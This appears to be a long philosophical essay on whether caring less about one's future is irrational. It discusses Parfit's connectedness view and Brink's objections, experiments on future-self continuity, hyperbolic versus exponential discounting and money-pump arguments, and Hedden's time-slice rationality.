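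Weighting future good by connectedness can favour staying addicted over recovering, even though recovery is a standard example of what prudence recommends. Suppose the rest of an addict's life will contain 60 units of good if he stays addicted and 100 if he recovers. His future self will be nine tenths connected to him if he stays addicted, but only half connected if he recovers. After weighting, staying addicted is worth 54 units and recovering is worth 50.

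Parfit could say that most addicts have other reasons to recover, such as hating their present way of life, and that the neo-Nazi has moral ones. That doesn't help with an addict who is content. A better reply would be to insist on the modest conclusion that the addict may care less about his future self but need not. We are not usually required to care less about someone because our ties are weaker. A man who cares as much about an old friend he rarely sees as about one he sees daily makes no mistake.

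Brink also objects that change need not reduce connectedness, because connectedness depends on influence rather than similarity. If someone changes career because she has reassessed her abilities and responsibilities, her earlier thinking produced her later goals, and that influence connects her earlier and later selves. The same is true of a change in character, provided that she plays a suitable part in shaping it.

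This weakens the objection about reform, because an addict who plans his recovery and carries it out stays connected to the man he becomes. Brink can still argue that either reform reduces connectedness, in which case the view gives the addict a reason not to recover, or it doesn't, in which case changes of character justify much less discounting than they seemed to. Parfit could accept the second option and keep his argument, because people also forget most of what happens to them and finish or abandon most of their plans. Over fifty years this removes many links, however deliberately they have shaped their characters.

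The third objection starts from the fact that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Thomas Reid pointed out in the eighteenth century that connections of memory don't work like this, which is a problem for Locke's theory. Psychological continuity does work like this, so Brink says that a psychological theory of identity has to use continuity. A is fully continuous with C however few direct links remain, so weaker connectedness gives her no reason to care less about C.

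Parfit claims that connectedness matters in its own right. He does not infer the discount from what identity consists in, so Brink's objection is not decisive. The case of the divided brain also suggests that what matters can be preserved without identity. Brink needs a further argument that continuity is the only relation that matters. If people lived for a thousand years, an unbroken chain of psychological connections might link Ana to someone who shared none of her memories, aims or beliefs, and it is not obvious that the chain alone should make her care about that person as much as about herself next week.

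However, *Rationality and Future Discounting*, a paper in the journal *Topoi*, argues that counting both relations can justify only a form of discounting that is irrational because others can exploit it. To see how this could happen, suppose continuity always contributes 0.4 to the weight of a future good, while connectedness contributes 0.6 at first and halves with each decade of delay. Goods 10, 20 and 30 years away then have weights of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475. Today Ana prefers 8 units of good in thirty years (worth 3.8 to her now) to 6 units in twenty (worth 3.3). But in twenty years she will prefer the 6 units, then immediate, to the 8 units still ten years away, which will be worth 5.6 to her. Someone could charge her one fee now to switch to the later good and another in twenty years to switch back. If only connectedness counted, and it fell by the same proportion every decade, her preference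 would never reverse.

Brink's last objection is that, even if connectedness matters, all the stages of Ana's life are equally parts of it, although she is now more closely connected to herself at 45 than at 70. If the whole person is the agent, she should have equal regard for each stage.

Parfit answered this by comparing a life to an extended family. All the members of the family are equally relatives, but my cousin has a weaker claim to my estate than my children do. So the parts of a family, or of a life, are not entitled to equal concern just because they are all equally parts of it. Brink replies that this takes the position of one family member, which corresponds to one stage of a life. He thinks the proper comparison is with something that belongs to the whole family, such as a house they all own. If they sold it, dividing the proceeds equally would seem right, even though some of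 them are more closely related than others.

The better comparison depends on whether Ana's choice today is more like disposing of her own property or managing property for everyone. Brink's case for the whole person as the agent supports the second. But a defender of Parfit can agree that the whole of Ana is the agent and say that she always deliberates at a particular time, when she is closer to some parts of her life than to others. Similarly, a father is a full member of his family but still has reasons to favour his children. Brink's reply shows that the equal status of the parts fits temporal neutrality well, but not that it rules out every special concern.

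### Great imprudence as a moral wrong

If Parfit is right, we cannot always call very imprudent people irrational, which is hard to accept in the worst cases. He describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that this may make him suffer greatly in fifty years. *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes Parfit's comment that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote". They do not yet exist and can't defend themselves, so their interests need special protection. Since the boy's attitude to his later self resembles an attitude to another person, Parfit proposes that we criticise him on moral grounds. It would be wrong for the boy to make somebody else suffer like that so that he could smoke, and great imprudence may be wrong for the same reason.

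People sometimes treat their later selves much as they treat others. Bartels and Rips describe an experiment in which Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy (2008) asked people how much of an unpleasant liquid they would drink for science. Those deciding for themselves next semester chose about as much as those deciding for the next participant, and both groups chose more than people who had to drink it immediately.

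The moral criticism has consequences that many would dislike. We usually think adults may take risks with their own health that they may not impose on others, because they consent to the risks they take themselves. If the smoker's later self is relevantly like another person, the boy's consent is not enough to justify the risk, and other people have a stronger case for stopping him. The criticism also fits the boy better than Ana, because he causes his later suffering whereas she only fails to prevent hers, and most people think it much worse to harm someone than to fail to help. If her duty to herself in 2046 is like a duty to a stranger, it may be no stronger than her duty to the actual stranger whose 10 units she could relieve instead.

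Parfit's proposal also does not establish Sidgwick's claim about reason. Someone who accepts the proposal can say that the boy acts wrongly, but needs a further argument to show that acting wrongly is irrational.

### Experiments on the future self

Parfit also claimed that we care less about our further future partly because we know that less of what we are now will survive into it. Psychologists have tested this claim.

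Bartels and Rips asked 39 students to rate how similar they would be to their present selves after various delays of up to 40 years, and what sum of money at each time would be worth as much to them as $100 tomorrow. Students were less patient over periods in which they expected their connectedness to drop more, with a correlation of −0.65 for the typical student. But when Bartels and Rips compared different students at the same delay, as Shane Frederick had in 2003, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.34, and just one was statistically significant. People expect to change fastest in the next few years, which is also when they discount most steeply per year, so the first result could reflect something else that follows the same pattern over time, such as how long a delay feels.

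To separate the effects of connectedness and delay, Bartels and Rips invented characters who undergo one large change, such as a religious conversion or a return from being kidnapped, after 10, 20 or 30 years. They asked students to choose between earlier and later payments on each character's behalf. The 36 students whose answers they used were less patient over periods containing the large change, averaging 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.18 for other periods. A further study used events chosen so that the large changes would not make the money less useful or less likely to arrive, and the difference was smaller, with averages of 2.96 and 3.11. In a fifth study, one comparison showed a similar effect and the other no significant difference.

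The students also rated how connected each character would remain. In the first of these studies, the average ratings were between 32 and 38 out of 100 even after 35 years and a large change. Nothing shows that a rating of 35 means that a person's pain should count for 35 per cent. If we could use the ratings as weights in this way, Ana ought to have the treatment whatever was going to happen to her.

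Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, manipulated people's sense of connection to their own future selves.

| Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 141 graduating students | Told them that graduation would or would not change their core identity | Those expecting change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait a year for a $120 gift card, against $51 |
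| 118 adults aged 18 to 29 | Told them that identity is unstable or stable in young adulthood, and let some choose the shop later | Those told it was unstable were less patient, whether or not they could choose later |
| 97 students | Asked how easily they could think of ten reasons, or two, why their identity would stay stable | The two-reason group waited 1.8 months longer to buy a laptop that was falling in price |
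| 71 adults online | Repeated the task with ten reasons or two | Money kept 54 per cent of its value over a year for the ten-reason group and 66 per cent for the two-reason group |
| 57 students | Measured connectedness, then patience three weeks later | The correlation was 0.29 |

The second study matters most for the philosophical question. Sidgwick allows people to discount for uncertainty, and someone who expects to change may not know what she will want. If this uncertainty explained the results, letting people choose the shop later should have reduced the effect of the manipulation, but it didn't. The effects were modest, however, with the manipulation accounting for 4 to 10 per cent of the variation in patience in the four experiments. The researchers replicated the gift-card finding in a separate study, but all of these samples were small.

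Bartels and Urminsky call their claims "strictly descriptive", and add that impatience of this kind might be justified if people's beliefs about their connectedness are accurate. Their experiments give some reason to doubt the accuracy of these beliefs. Trying to think of ten reasons why one will stay the same, instead of two, makes stability seem doubtful without changing how stable one will be. Parfit's argument does not justify discounting one's future because of a feeling produced in this way.

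More recent work has gone beyond small groups of students. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel (2025) as a larger continuation of earlier, typically small-scale research on people's sense of continuity with their future selves. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal discounting and self-continuity*, describe patterns that depend on age, which is a reason not to generalise from twenty-year-olds. 高 and 辛 (2026), in *自我连续性如何影响经济行为*, use self-continuity to explain people's tendency to persist with something because they have already spent money on it.

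Hershfield and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection by showing people their own aged faces. In the first study, students wearing virtual-reality headsets saw themselves in a virtual mirror, either as they were or as they might look at 70, and then divided an imaginary $1,000 between four uses. Those who saw the older face put about twice as much into retirement savings. In the second study, students saw either their own aged face or another participant's, to test whether a reminder of old age was enough. In all four studies, those who saw their own future selves were more willing to wait for money. But the samples were again small. The Money and Pensions Service's *Increasing saving with future self computer aged photos* reports 50 students in the first study and 21 in the second.

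A much larger trial with real money found less. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, randomly divided 48,853 Mexican savers into two groups and sent both groups messages encouraging them to save. One group's messages also invited them to take a selfie and see it aged by about twenty years, and 28 per cent of that group did so. The researchers had planned to test whether more people would sign up for regular deposits or make any voluntary contribution, and neither difference was statistically significant. The rate of one-off contributions, which they analysed only later, was 1.7 per cent in the selfie group and 1.5 per cent in the other. Even this small difference may not come from a closer bond with the future self, because the other group received nothing as entertaining as an aged selfie.

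Suppose a picture of her aged face persuaded Ana to have the treatment. She might have been imagining 2046 too faintly, and the picture corrected this. Parfit himself thought a failure of imagination can lead people to neglect their future. Or she might have imagined 2046 clearly and cared less because she expected to change, in which case the picture made her care more without giving her any new reason to. The experiments show what moves people to provide for their future, but because Ana would make the same choice in both cases, they cannot settle whether it would have been irrational for her to refuse.

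## Preferring nearer goods: discounting and preference reversal

People often favour the near future simply because it is near, even when they expect to change very little. David Hume noticed that this can undo their resolutions. When he considered what he would do in a year's time, he always resolved to choose the greater good, but as the day approached, "a new inclination to the present good springs up". Parfit, who quotes the passage in *Rationality and Time*, gives the example of removing a plaster from his leg. Five minutes beforehand he decides to wrench it off, because a moment's agony seems better than easing it off hair by hair, but when the moment comes he changes his mind.

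Near bias does not always lead to preference reversal. Someone can count later goods for less all her life and never go back on a decision. Whether her preferences reverse depends on how her concern declines as the delay gets longer. Economists and psychologists usually describe this decline with one of two formulas.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Suppose a reward will be worth *A* units to a person when she gets it, and she has to wait *D* days. If she discounts exponentially, its value to her now is

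*A* × *d*^*D*

where *d*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With *d* = 0.9, a reward of 100 units is worth 90 units if it is a day away and 81 if it is two days away. Each extra day removes a tenth of whatever value is left. Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937. According to Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, he had no argument for it beyond convenience, and he explicitly denied that it had any bearing on how people ought to choose.

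If she discounts hyperbolically, the value is

*A* / (1 + *kD*)

where a larger *k* means steeper discounting. With *k* = 1 per day, a reward of 100 units is worth 50 if it is a day away and about 33 if it is two days away. The first day of waiting removes half the value, but the hundredth removes only about 1 per cent of what is left. Podgorski cites work by Ainslie and Haslam (1992) as early evidence that people's actual discounting is closer to this curve than to the exponential one.

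Suppose Ana can have either 50 units of enjoyment on day 10 or 100 units on day 15. The table shows what the two rewards are worth to her on different days, with the smaller reward first.

| Day on which she compares them | Hyperbolic, *k* = 1 | Exponential, *d* = 0.9 | Exponential, *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 and 6.25 | 17.4 and 20.6 | 5.4 and 3.5 |
| 6 | 10 and 10 | 32.8 and 38.7 | 20.5 and 13.4 |
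| 7 | 12.5 and 11.1 | 36.5 and 43.0 | 25.6 and 16.8 |
| 10 | 50 and 16.7 | 50 and 59.0 | 50 and 32.8 |

If she discounts hyperbolically, she prefers the larger reward on day 0, is indifferent on day 6, and prefers the smaller one after that. She has learned nothing new, and the rewards haven't changed. This is a preference reversal, in which the passage of time alone changes which of two dated rewards a person prefers.

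An exponential discounter never switches. On day *t* she compares 50 × *d*^(10 − *t*) with 100 × *d*^(15 − *t*). Dividing both by *d*^(10 − *t*) leaves a comparison between 50 and 100 × *d*^5, in which *t* no longer appears. She prefers the larger reward on every day if *d* is above about 0.87, and the smaller reward on every day if *d* is below that. Robert Strotz proved the general result in 1955: if a person discounts in the same way at every date, only exponential discounting guarantees that she will stick to her plans. (Not discounting at all counts as exponential discounting with *d* = 1.)

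### Paying to go round in a circle

Many economists took Strotz's result to show that exponential discounting is the rational kind, because other people can exploit someone whose preferences reverse. Suppose Ana discounts hyperbolically and holds a ticket for the smaller reward. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange it for a ticket for the larger reward if she pays 1 unit. The exchange is worth about 1.7 units to her, so she accepts. On day 7, the trader offers to change the ticket back for another unit. This exchange is worth about 1.4 units to her, so she accepts again. She now has the ticket she started with and has paid 2 units.

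Ana could avoid this loss by thinking ahead. If she knows on day 0 that she will change back on day 7, she has no reason to pay for the first exchange. But Arif Ahmed's *Rationality and Future Discounting* describes two trades that a person will accept even if she foresees both. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, a Thursday unit is worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit to her, but by Tuesday it is worth only 0.2.

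| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| What she has at the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade, in which she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade, in which she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

She ends up 10 units worse off on each day. Foresight doesn't help. She knows on Monday that she will accept Tuesday's trade whether or not she accepts Monday's. If she refuses Monday's trade, she will end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, which on Monday she values at 86 Wednesday units. If she accepts it, she will end up with 50 and 50, which she values at 90. So she accepts, although she would much rather keep what she had at the start, which she values at 108. To keep it, she would need a way to stop herself from trading on Tuesday.

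Callender doubts that such losses show irrationality. The trader has to know when a person's preferences will change and how much she will pay, and most of us never meet anyone like that. A hyperbolic curve can also be so close to an exponential one that the difference never matters in a lifetime. These are good reasons not to worry much about traders, but they don't fully answer the argument. On both Monday and Tuesday, Alice prefers 60 and 60 to 50 and 50, yet her own choices take her from the first schedule to the second. People may do something similar without any trader who knows their preferences. Ahmed mentions people who buy annual gym memberships and then hardly go, though he notes that overconfidence may explain this instead.

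### People who become more patient

The argument also assumes that Ana discounts on day 7 as she did on day 0. Callender borrows three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy that make this assumption easier to see:

- **Stationarity** is about her preferences on a single day. If she now prefers 100 units on day 15 to 50 on day 10, she must also now prefer 100 units on day 5 to 50 today.
- **Consistency** is about the same two rewards on different days. If she prefers the 100 units on day 0, she must still prefer them on day 10.
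- **Invariance** is about what happens when the rewards and the day of choice all move by the same amount. If today she prefers 50 units at once to 100 in five days, she must have the same preference on day 10 between 50 units then and 100 five days later.

Any two of the conditions of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. (Ahmed and Podgorski use "stationarity" for what Callender calls invariance.) With *k* = 1 on every day, Ana satisfies invariance but violates stationarity, so she cannot be consistent. If she violated invariance too, she might be consistent.

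Ahmed discusses a case from the biologist Peter Sozou in which this happens for a good reason. Suppose Ana might die on any day but does not know how dangerous her surroundings are. On one natural assumption about how likely each level of danger is, her chance of surviving *D* more days is 1/(1 + *D*), which is the hyperbolic formula with *k* = 1. On day 0 she therefore values the two rewards at 4.5 and 6.25 units, as in the table. But each day she survives is evidence that her surroundings are fairly safe. By day 10, her chance of surviving another five days has risen to 11/16, so the larger reward is worth about 69 units to her and she still prefers it to the smaller reward of 50. Sozou thought that such a person's preferences would reverse, but Ahmed points out that they would not.

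Ana is discounting for uncertainty, which Sidgwick allowed, so her case does not justify pure near bias. But it makes a common experimental finding harder to interpret. Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. These preferences violate stationarity, but they don't show that anyone has changed their mind, and most researchers don't ask the same people again a year later. One team that did return to its subjects, in rural Nigeria, found that 43.4 per cent of them were inconsistent, and only about half of these also violated stationarity. Callender adds that the other inconsistent subjects tended to be short of money after an unexpected fall in income, which is a good reason to change one's mind.

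Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments are even weaker evidence about discounting. A child could get a larger reward by waiting for the experimenter to come back, but did not know how long that would take. A child who gave up might have reasonably concluded that the wait would be too long.

Growing more patient is harder to explain in the case of pure near bias. Ahmed asks why merely having lived longer should affect how much Alice cares about her future. Podgorski replies that someone can think it permissible to become more patient without thinking that her age is a reason to, since a permissible change of preference may have no reason behind it. If Podgorski is right, a hyperbolic preference on a single day is not enough to show that someone is irrational. We would also need to know what the person will prefer later, and it would be strange if Ana's attitude today were irrational only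 because of what she will want next week.

### Consistency without prudence

Even if the exploitation argument succeeds, it shows only that Ana's preferences at different times conflict. She could remove the conflict by caring less about the future. With *d* = 0.8, she would prefer the smaller reward on every day, and no trader could get her to pay to switch rewards and then pay again to switch back.

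An exponential discounter who discounts steeply can be absurdly imprudent. With *d* = 0.5 per day, she would accept a million units of pain in twenty days' time to avoid a single unit today, because the million units would count for only about 0.95 of a unit. She would have made the same choice if asked a month ago.

Ana's original choice was between 2 units of pain today and 10 units in twenty years. Suppose one version of her discounts exponentially by 10 per cent a year. The later pain then counts as about 1.2 units, and she refuses the treatment. Another version discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 0.01 per year. For her the later pain counts as about 8.3 units, and she has the treatment. The exploitation argument counts against only the second version, although she comes much closer to Sidgwick's ideal.

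The argument also does not apply to the version of Ana who cares only about today. She would strictly prefer a trade only if it gave her something that same day, and no later trade could take that away. So no series of trades she strictly prefers could leave her worse off on some days and better off on none.

Earlier economists were less tolerant of steep discounting. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons wrote that someone of perfect good sense would allow for uncertainty but that "time should have no influence". Modern economists usually treat a high discount rate as a matter of taste and criticise only inconsistent preferences. This suits a Humean, who thinks no aim is irrational in itself, but it means the exploitation argument cannot rule out a consistent preference for nearer goods, which Sidgwick wanted his principle to rule out.

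### What "neutrality" means in a recent derivation

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, derives exponential discounting from premises that sound much closer to Sidgwick's. The preprint, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, distinguishes two kinds of neutrality:

- **Tensed neutrality** means that it should not matter whether an event is past, present or future.
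- **Tenseless neutrality** means that an event's calendar date should not matter in itself.

Between day 0 and day 10, the rewards keep their dates and only the position of the present changes. If that position does not matter, Ana must keep her preference, so tensed neutrality implies consistency. If we move the rewards and the day of choice together, only the calendar dates change, so tenseless neutrality implies invariance. Consistency and invariance together imply stationarity. Stationarity and four standard axioms about preference, which Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein set out in 1982, together imply exponential discounting.

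This is a much weaker kind of neutrality than Sidgwick's. With *d* = 0.8, Ana satisfies both conditions. She prefers 50 units on day 10 to 100 units on day 15 whenever we ask her, and she would have the same preference about any similar pair of rewards five days apart. Her only ground for preferring the smaller reward is that it comes five days earlier, and Sidgwick said that a mere difference of "priority and posteriority" is no reasonable ground for greater concern.

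The preprint acknowledges that its two conditions settle the form of the discount curve but leave the rate open, so Ana may discount steeply, not discount at all, or even count later goods for more. It also considers a stricter condition that rules out discounting altogether by requiring that the length of time between two rewards not matter either. This does give equal concern, but only by forbidding what Proximus, Parfit's imaginary man who cares less about later pains, says he is entitled to consider. Callender suspects that anyone who adopts this condition must give up the Humean view that preferences can be criticised only as a set.

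The weaker conditions are also open to doubt. Strotz wanted champagne on his birthday and not a week later, so the date mattered to him. Katie Steele replies that birthday champagne is a different good from ordinary champagne. Changes in the person are more troublesome. Callender once preferred coffee ice cream and now prefers chocolate, and he does not think it irrational not to act on his earlier preference. He suggests that exponential discounting may therefore be a reasonable standard only where a person's preferences are stable.

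### Is pure near bias permissible?

If consistency allows any rate of discounting, we need some other way to decide whether near bias is a mistake. In *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, Latham, Miller and Norton, who question the contrast, report that philosophers often assume that near bias is irrational but that preferring to have pains in the past is not. The blog post *Should We Delay Gratification?* accepts Sidgwick's view but calls it "especially difficult to argue for". Yu's doctoral thesis, *Time Biases and Rationality* (2025), partially defends both near bias and the preference for having pains in the past.

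Michael Slote challenged temporal neutrality in *Goods and Virtues* (1983). Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, quotes his claim that we naturally think of some times of life as more important than others, and treats it as part of a defence of pure time preference. Even if the claim is true, it gives little support to near bias, because the importance of a time depends on the person's age then, not on how far away it is. Suppose the years from 30 to 60 matter twice as much as other years. A woman of 25 should then prefer a pleasure at 35 to a slightly greater one next year, whereas near bias recommends the opposite. If she still holds this view at 70, she will think the most important part of her life is over.

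Anyone who defends near bias has to explain why nearness matters. Dale Dorsey accepts temporal neutrality, but in 2019 he set out a case for near bias that he thought the usual defences of neutrality could not answer. As Podgorski explains it, the case starts from the fact that we may give extra weight to the interests of our friends and family. Perhaps a person may also give extra weight to the parts of her own life to which she has the strongest "bonds of concern", and for most of us these are the nearer parts.

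Podgorski argues that hardly any of the usual reasons for favouring some people over others apply to favouring nearer future selves over later ones. We may owe our parents something for raising us, but Ana's self next month has done no more for her than her self in 2046 has. Friends have shared experiences with us, but Ana has shared no more with one future self than with the other. Dorsey can reply that simply caring more about someone can be a reason to favour them. Podgorski answers that if caring more about someone just means giving their interests more weight, it cannot justify itself, any more than favouring people with green eyes can. If it means something richer, like love, it may justify partiality, but near bias is no evidence that Ana loves her self next month more than her self in 2046.

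Ahmed considers Parfit's appeal to psychological connectedness the most promising justification for near bias, but argues that discounting on this basis makes people exploitable. His argument does not depend on also counting psychological continuity. Suppose only connectedness matters, and a person loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day (much too fast, as Ahmed admits). If memories and traits count equally, delaying a good by one day reduces its value by about 32 per cent if the delay begins tomorrow, but by only about 28 per cent if it begins the day after. Her discount rate falls for more distant goods because the connections that remain are mostly the longer-lasting character traits. This undermines one justification for near bias, but it does not show that exponential near bias is irrational, since Ahmed's objection is about exploitation.

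Podgorski objects to the same justification more directly. Jeff McMahan imagined a man of twenty who will die within five years unless he takes a cure that wipes his memory and transforms his personality. The cure would give him about sixty more years, but McMahan thought most of us would doubt that he should take it. Podgorski replies with a case about pain. Jekyll needs a painful operation and also a pill that, for a day, will give him a different personality and no memory of his past. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. It seems clear that he should choose the one hour, even though he is barely connected to the man who would suffer for two.

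If connectedness mattered, Jekyll ought to be tempted by the longer operation. Podgorski thinks present aims explain our reactions better. The man of twenty cares now about his projects and friends, and the cure would end those attachments. But Jekyll now wants to avoid pain whenever it comes, so he has no reason to choose more of it. This is a good reply to the view that weaker connections make suffering matter less, though it depends on what Jekyll happens to want.

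Callender questions whether we can separate pure near bias from other attitudes at all, since people age, lose opportunities and get closer to death as time passes. He compares distance in time with distance in space. Someone who won't go to a baseball game because it is too far away usually objects to the traffic, and would happily go if she could get there instantly. Nobody tries to isolate a "pure" preference for nearby stadiums. He adds that steep hyperbolic discounting may be the best policy for people who live with hunger or serious danger.

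It is hard to tell from what people do whether they have a pure near bias. Parfit gives a case in which someone with this bias acts as if he lacked it. He can have a painful treatment now, or wait a year for new equipment that will make it half as painful. His near bias also halves his concern about pain a year away, so he cares only a quarter as much about the later treatment as about having it now. Yet he may choose to have it now, because he cannot face a year of dread.

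But an attitude is not rational just because it is difficult to detect. We can ask Ana whether she would still refuse the treatment if she were sure that she would live to feel the later pain, that it would hurt just as much and that waiting for it would not bother her. If she would, her reason is not uncertainty or dread. Callender thinks that removing everything associated with time takes us to worlds so unlike ours that our preferences there tell us little. That may be true of worlds where people never age, but it is much less plausible about two headaches a week apart, where a person can be almost certain that nothing else important will change.

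Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees with Callender that if discounting for time is permissible, there is no good reason to allow only the exponential kind. But temporal neutralists deny that it is permissible and think the correct rate is zero. Callender reports that Greene also argues that a preference can be irrational even if it is only partly based on time. Ana might refuse the treatment partly because she may not live another twenty years and partly because twenty years is a long way off. If the uncertainty alone would not justify her refusal, she still has to defend giving weight to the delay itself.

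Callender gives one example of a permissible preference based on timing alone. Suppose a person can see the same opera this month or next month, and the two evenings are otherwise alike. She has to choose one, and nobody would call her irrational for choosing the earlier one. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who thinks that timing may never influence a choice. But she gives up nothing by going early, whereas Ana accepts 8 more units of pain than she needs to. People may use nearness to break a tie, but it does not follow that they may let it outweigh a difference of that size.

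## Whether rationality makes demands across time

The exploitation argument assumes that a person is irrational if her preferences on Monday conflict with her preferences on Tuesday, even if each day's preferences make sense alone. Whether she is depends on what kind of requirements rationality imposes. A requirement at a time (synchronic) concerns only the attitudes a person has at one moment. For example, she must not intend to spend all of tomorrow in Paris and also all of it in Rome. A requirement across time (diachronic) links her attitudes at different moments. One such requirement might be that if she decided on Monday to have an operation on Friday, and has learned nothing relevant since, she must still intend on Friday to have it.

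A person can meet every rational requirement that applies at a single time and still abandon every plan she makes. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a bookshop to look at a book, but before he finds it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study. At each point Jeremy has a coherent aim and takes a sensible step towards it. After two or three changes he should arguably have stopped expecting to finish anything, since an unfounded expectation violates a requirement of this kind. But he could meet that requirement too, by setting off on each errand with a realistic view of his chances.

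### Time-slice rationality

Brian Hedden thinks that there are no requirements across time, and Sarah Moss defends theories of the same kind. A "time-slice" is a person at a moment, though Hedden does not insist that people literally have temporal parts. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, states the view as two claims, which he defends there only for beliefs:

- **Synchronicity:** what attitudes a person ought to have at a time does not directly depend on her attitudes at other times.
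- **Impartiality:** her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role in settling what she ought to think as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

A person's past can still matter indirectly, for example through what she now remembers. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) supports time-slice theories by comparing them with ethical theories. She thinks our account of someone torn between two interpretations of a decision should follow our account of someone torn between values that cannot be ranked.

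The view may seem too permissive. Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, whereas physicists who disagree with each other at a conference do not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. He thinks a body of evidence supports only one state of opinion, so most of the time Frank's evidence doesn't support his opinions, and we need no further rule against changing one's mind.

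This explanation doesn't carry over easily to plans. A person's values often fail to settle what to do, even if the evidence always settles what to believe. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose neither option is better, but they are not exactly equal either, so a small improvement to one would not decide the matter. If he decides on Monday to stay and on Tuesday to leave, both choices fit his values. Hedden could say that nothing is wrong with this, or he could extend a suggestion he makes about belief, that a person ought never to be disposed to swap her present attitudes for others. But he admits that people do not always act on their dispositions, so this rule would still allow some dramatic changes.

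### Identity and access

Hedden's first argument for the view comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman he calls Pre enters a teletransporter, which destroys her body and creates two exact copies, Lefty and Righty. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. But if Lefty learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence without settling that dispute. A rule that each person must update her own earlier opinions would make the answer depend on whether Lefty is Pre. Hedden concludes that requirements of rationality should not mention identity over time.

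One could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both copies have with Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and asks why it should affect what Lefty ought to believe when only evidence bears on the truth. That is a good question about beliefs but a weaker one about plans, because an intention isn't supposed to track the truth. If Pre had begun a novel, Lefty might have a reason to finish it because she inherited the project, whether or not she is Pre.

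Hedden's later work also weakens the argument from puzzle cases. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, he points out that it is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its denial, but not for two agents to believe one each, and that in some strange cases it is unclear whether there is one agent or two. If such cases don't discredit the rule against contradicting oneself, similar cases are not enough to discredit every requirement across time.

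The second argument starts from the idea that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective, which Hedden takes to be one's present mental state. He borrows a case from Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians replace her memory of the voyage with a false memory of the mountains. Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way she sees them and is certain of her route. Once she arrives, she would have the same memory whichever way the coin had landed, so she should be only 50 per cent confident that she came by the mountains. The standard rule for updating beliefs tells her to remain certain, because she has learned nothing new about her route.

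Similarly, it would be odd to call someone irrational for breaking a resolution she has forgotten. A defender of requirements across time can exempt her, but if the requirement applies only to plans she still remembers, Hedden can say that her memory of the plan explains why breaking it is irrational. A better reply is that reasoning itself takes time. Podgorski (2016), replying to Hedden, proposes that norms across time govern processes rather than mere changes of attitude. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) gives an example of what such a norm might require, arguing that we need at least one requirement across time, to fill in the details of partial plans. Someone who intends to visit Rome in June but hasn't thought about how to get there violates no requirement today. If she never thinks about it, she has failed at something, though it is hard to say exactly when.

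### Alice against herself

Alice trades away her well-being on Monday and Tuesday although she would rather keep what she started with, so she seems to be a counterexample to time-slice rationality. Hedden replies that such cases have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The table shows how much Alice would value, on each day, the four possible outcomes of her trades, in units of Wednesday's well-being.

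| Trades Alice accepts | Wednesday | Thursday | Value to her on Monday | Value to her on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, Alice does better by accepting that day's trade, whatever she does on the other day, yet on both days she prefers making neither trade to making both. When two prisoners betray each other, most people conclude that they were unlucky in their situation, not that the pair was irrational. Hedden thinks we should say the same about Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday.

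Treating one woman as two prisoners may look like begging the question, so Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives an independent argument. He thinks that when a person decides what to do, her options must be things she can do and believes she can do, and that what they are must depend only on her beliefs and desires. For example, it would be strange to call a hiker irrational for looking for another crossing if she could ford a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can. Hedden argues that only decisions made in the present meet all three conditions. Alice cannot bring about a series of trades over two days by deciding on it, so the series is not something she rationally ought or ought not to do.

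But if Alice believes on Monday that she can bind herself to refuse Tuesday's trade, she ought to decide to accept the first trade and refuse the second, and merely accepting the first would be irrational. If she makes this decision and then changes her mind on Tuesday, Hedden thinks both decisions may have been rational and her only mistake was believing that she could bind herself.

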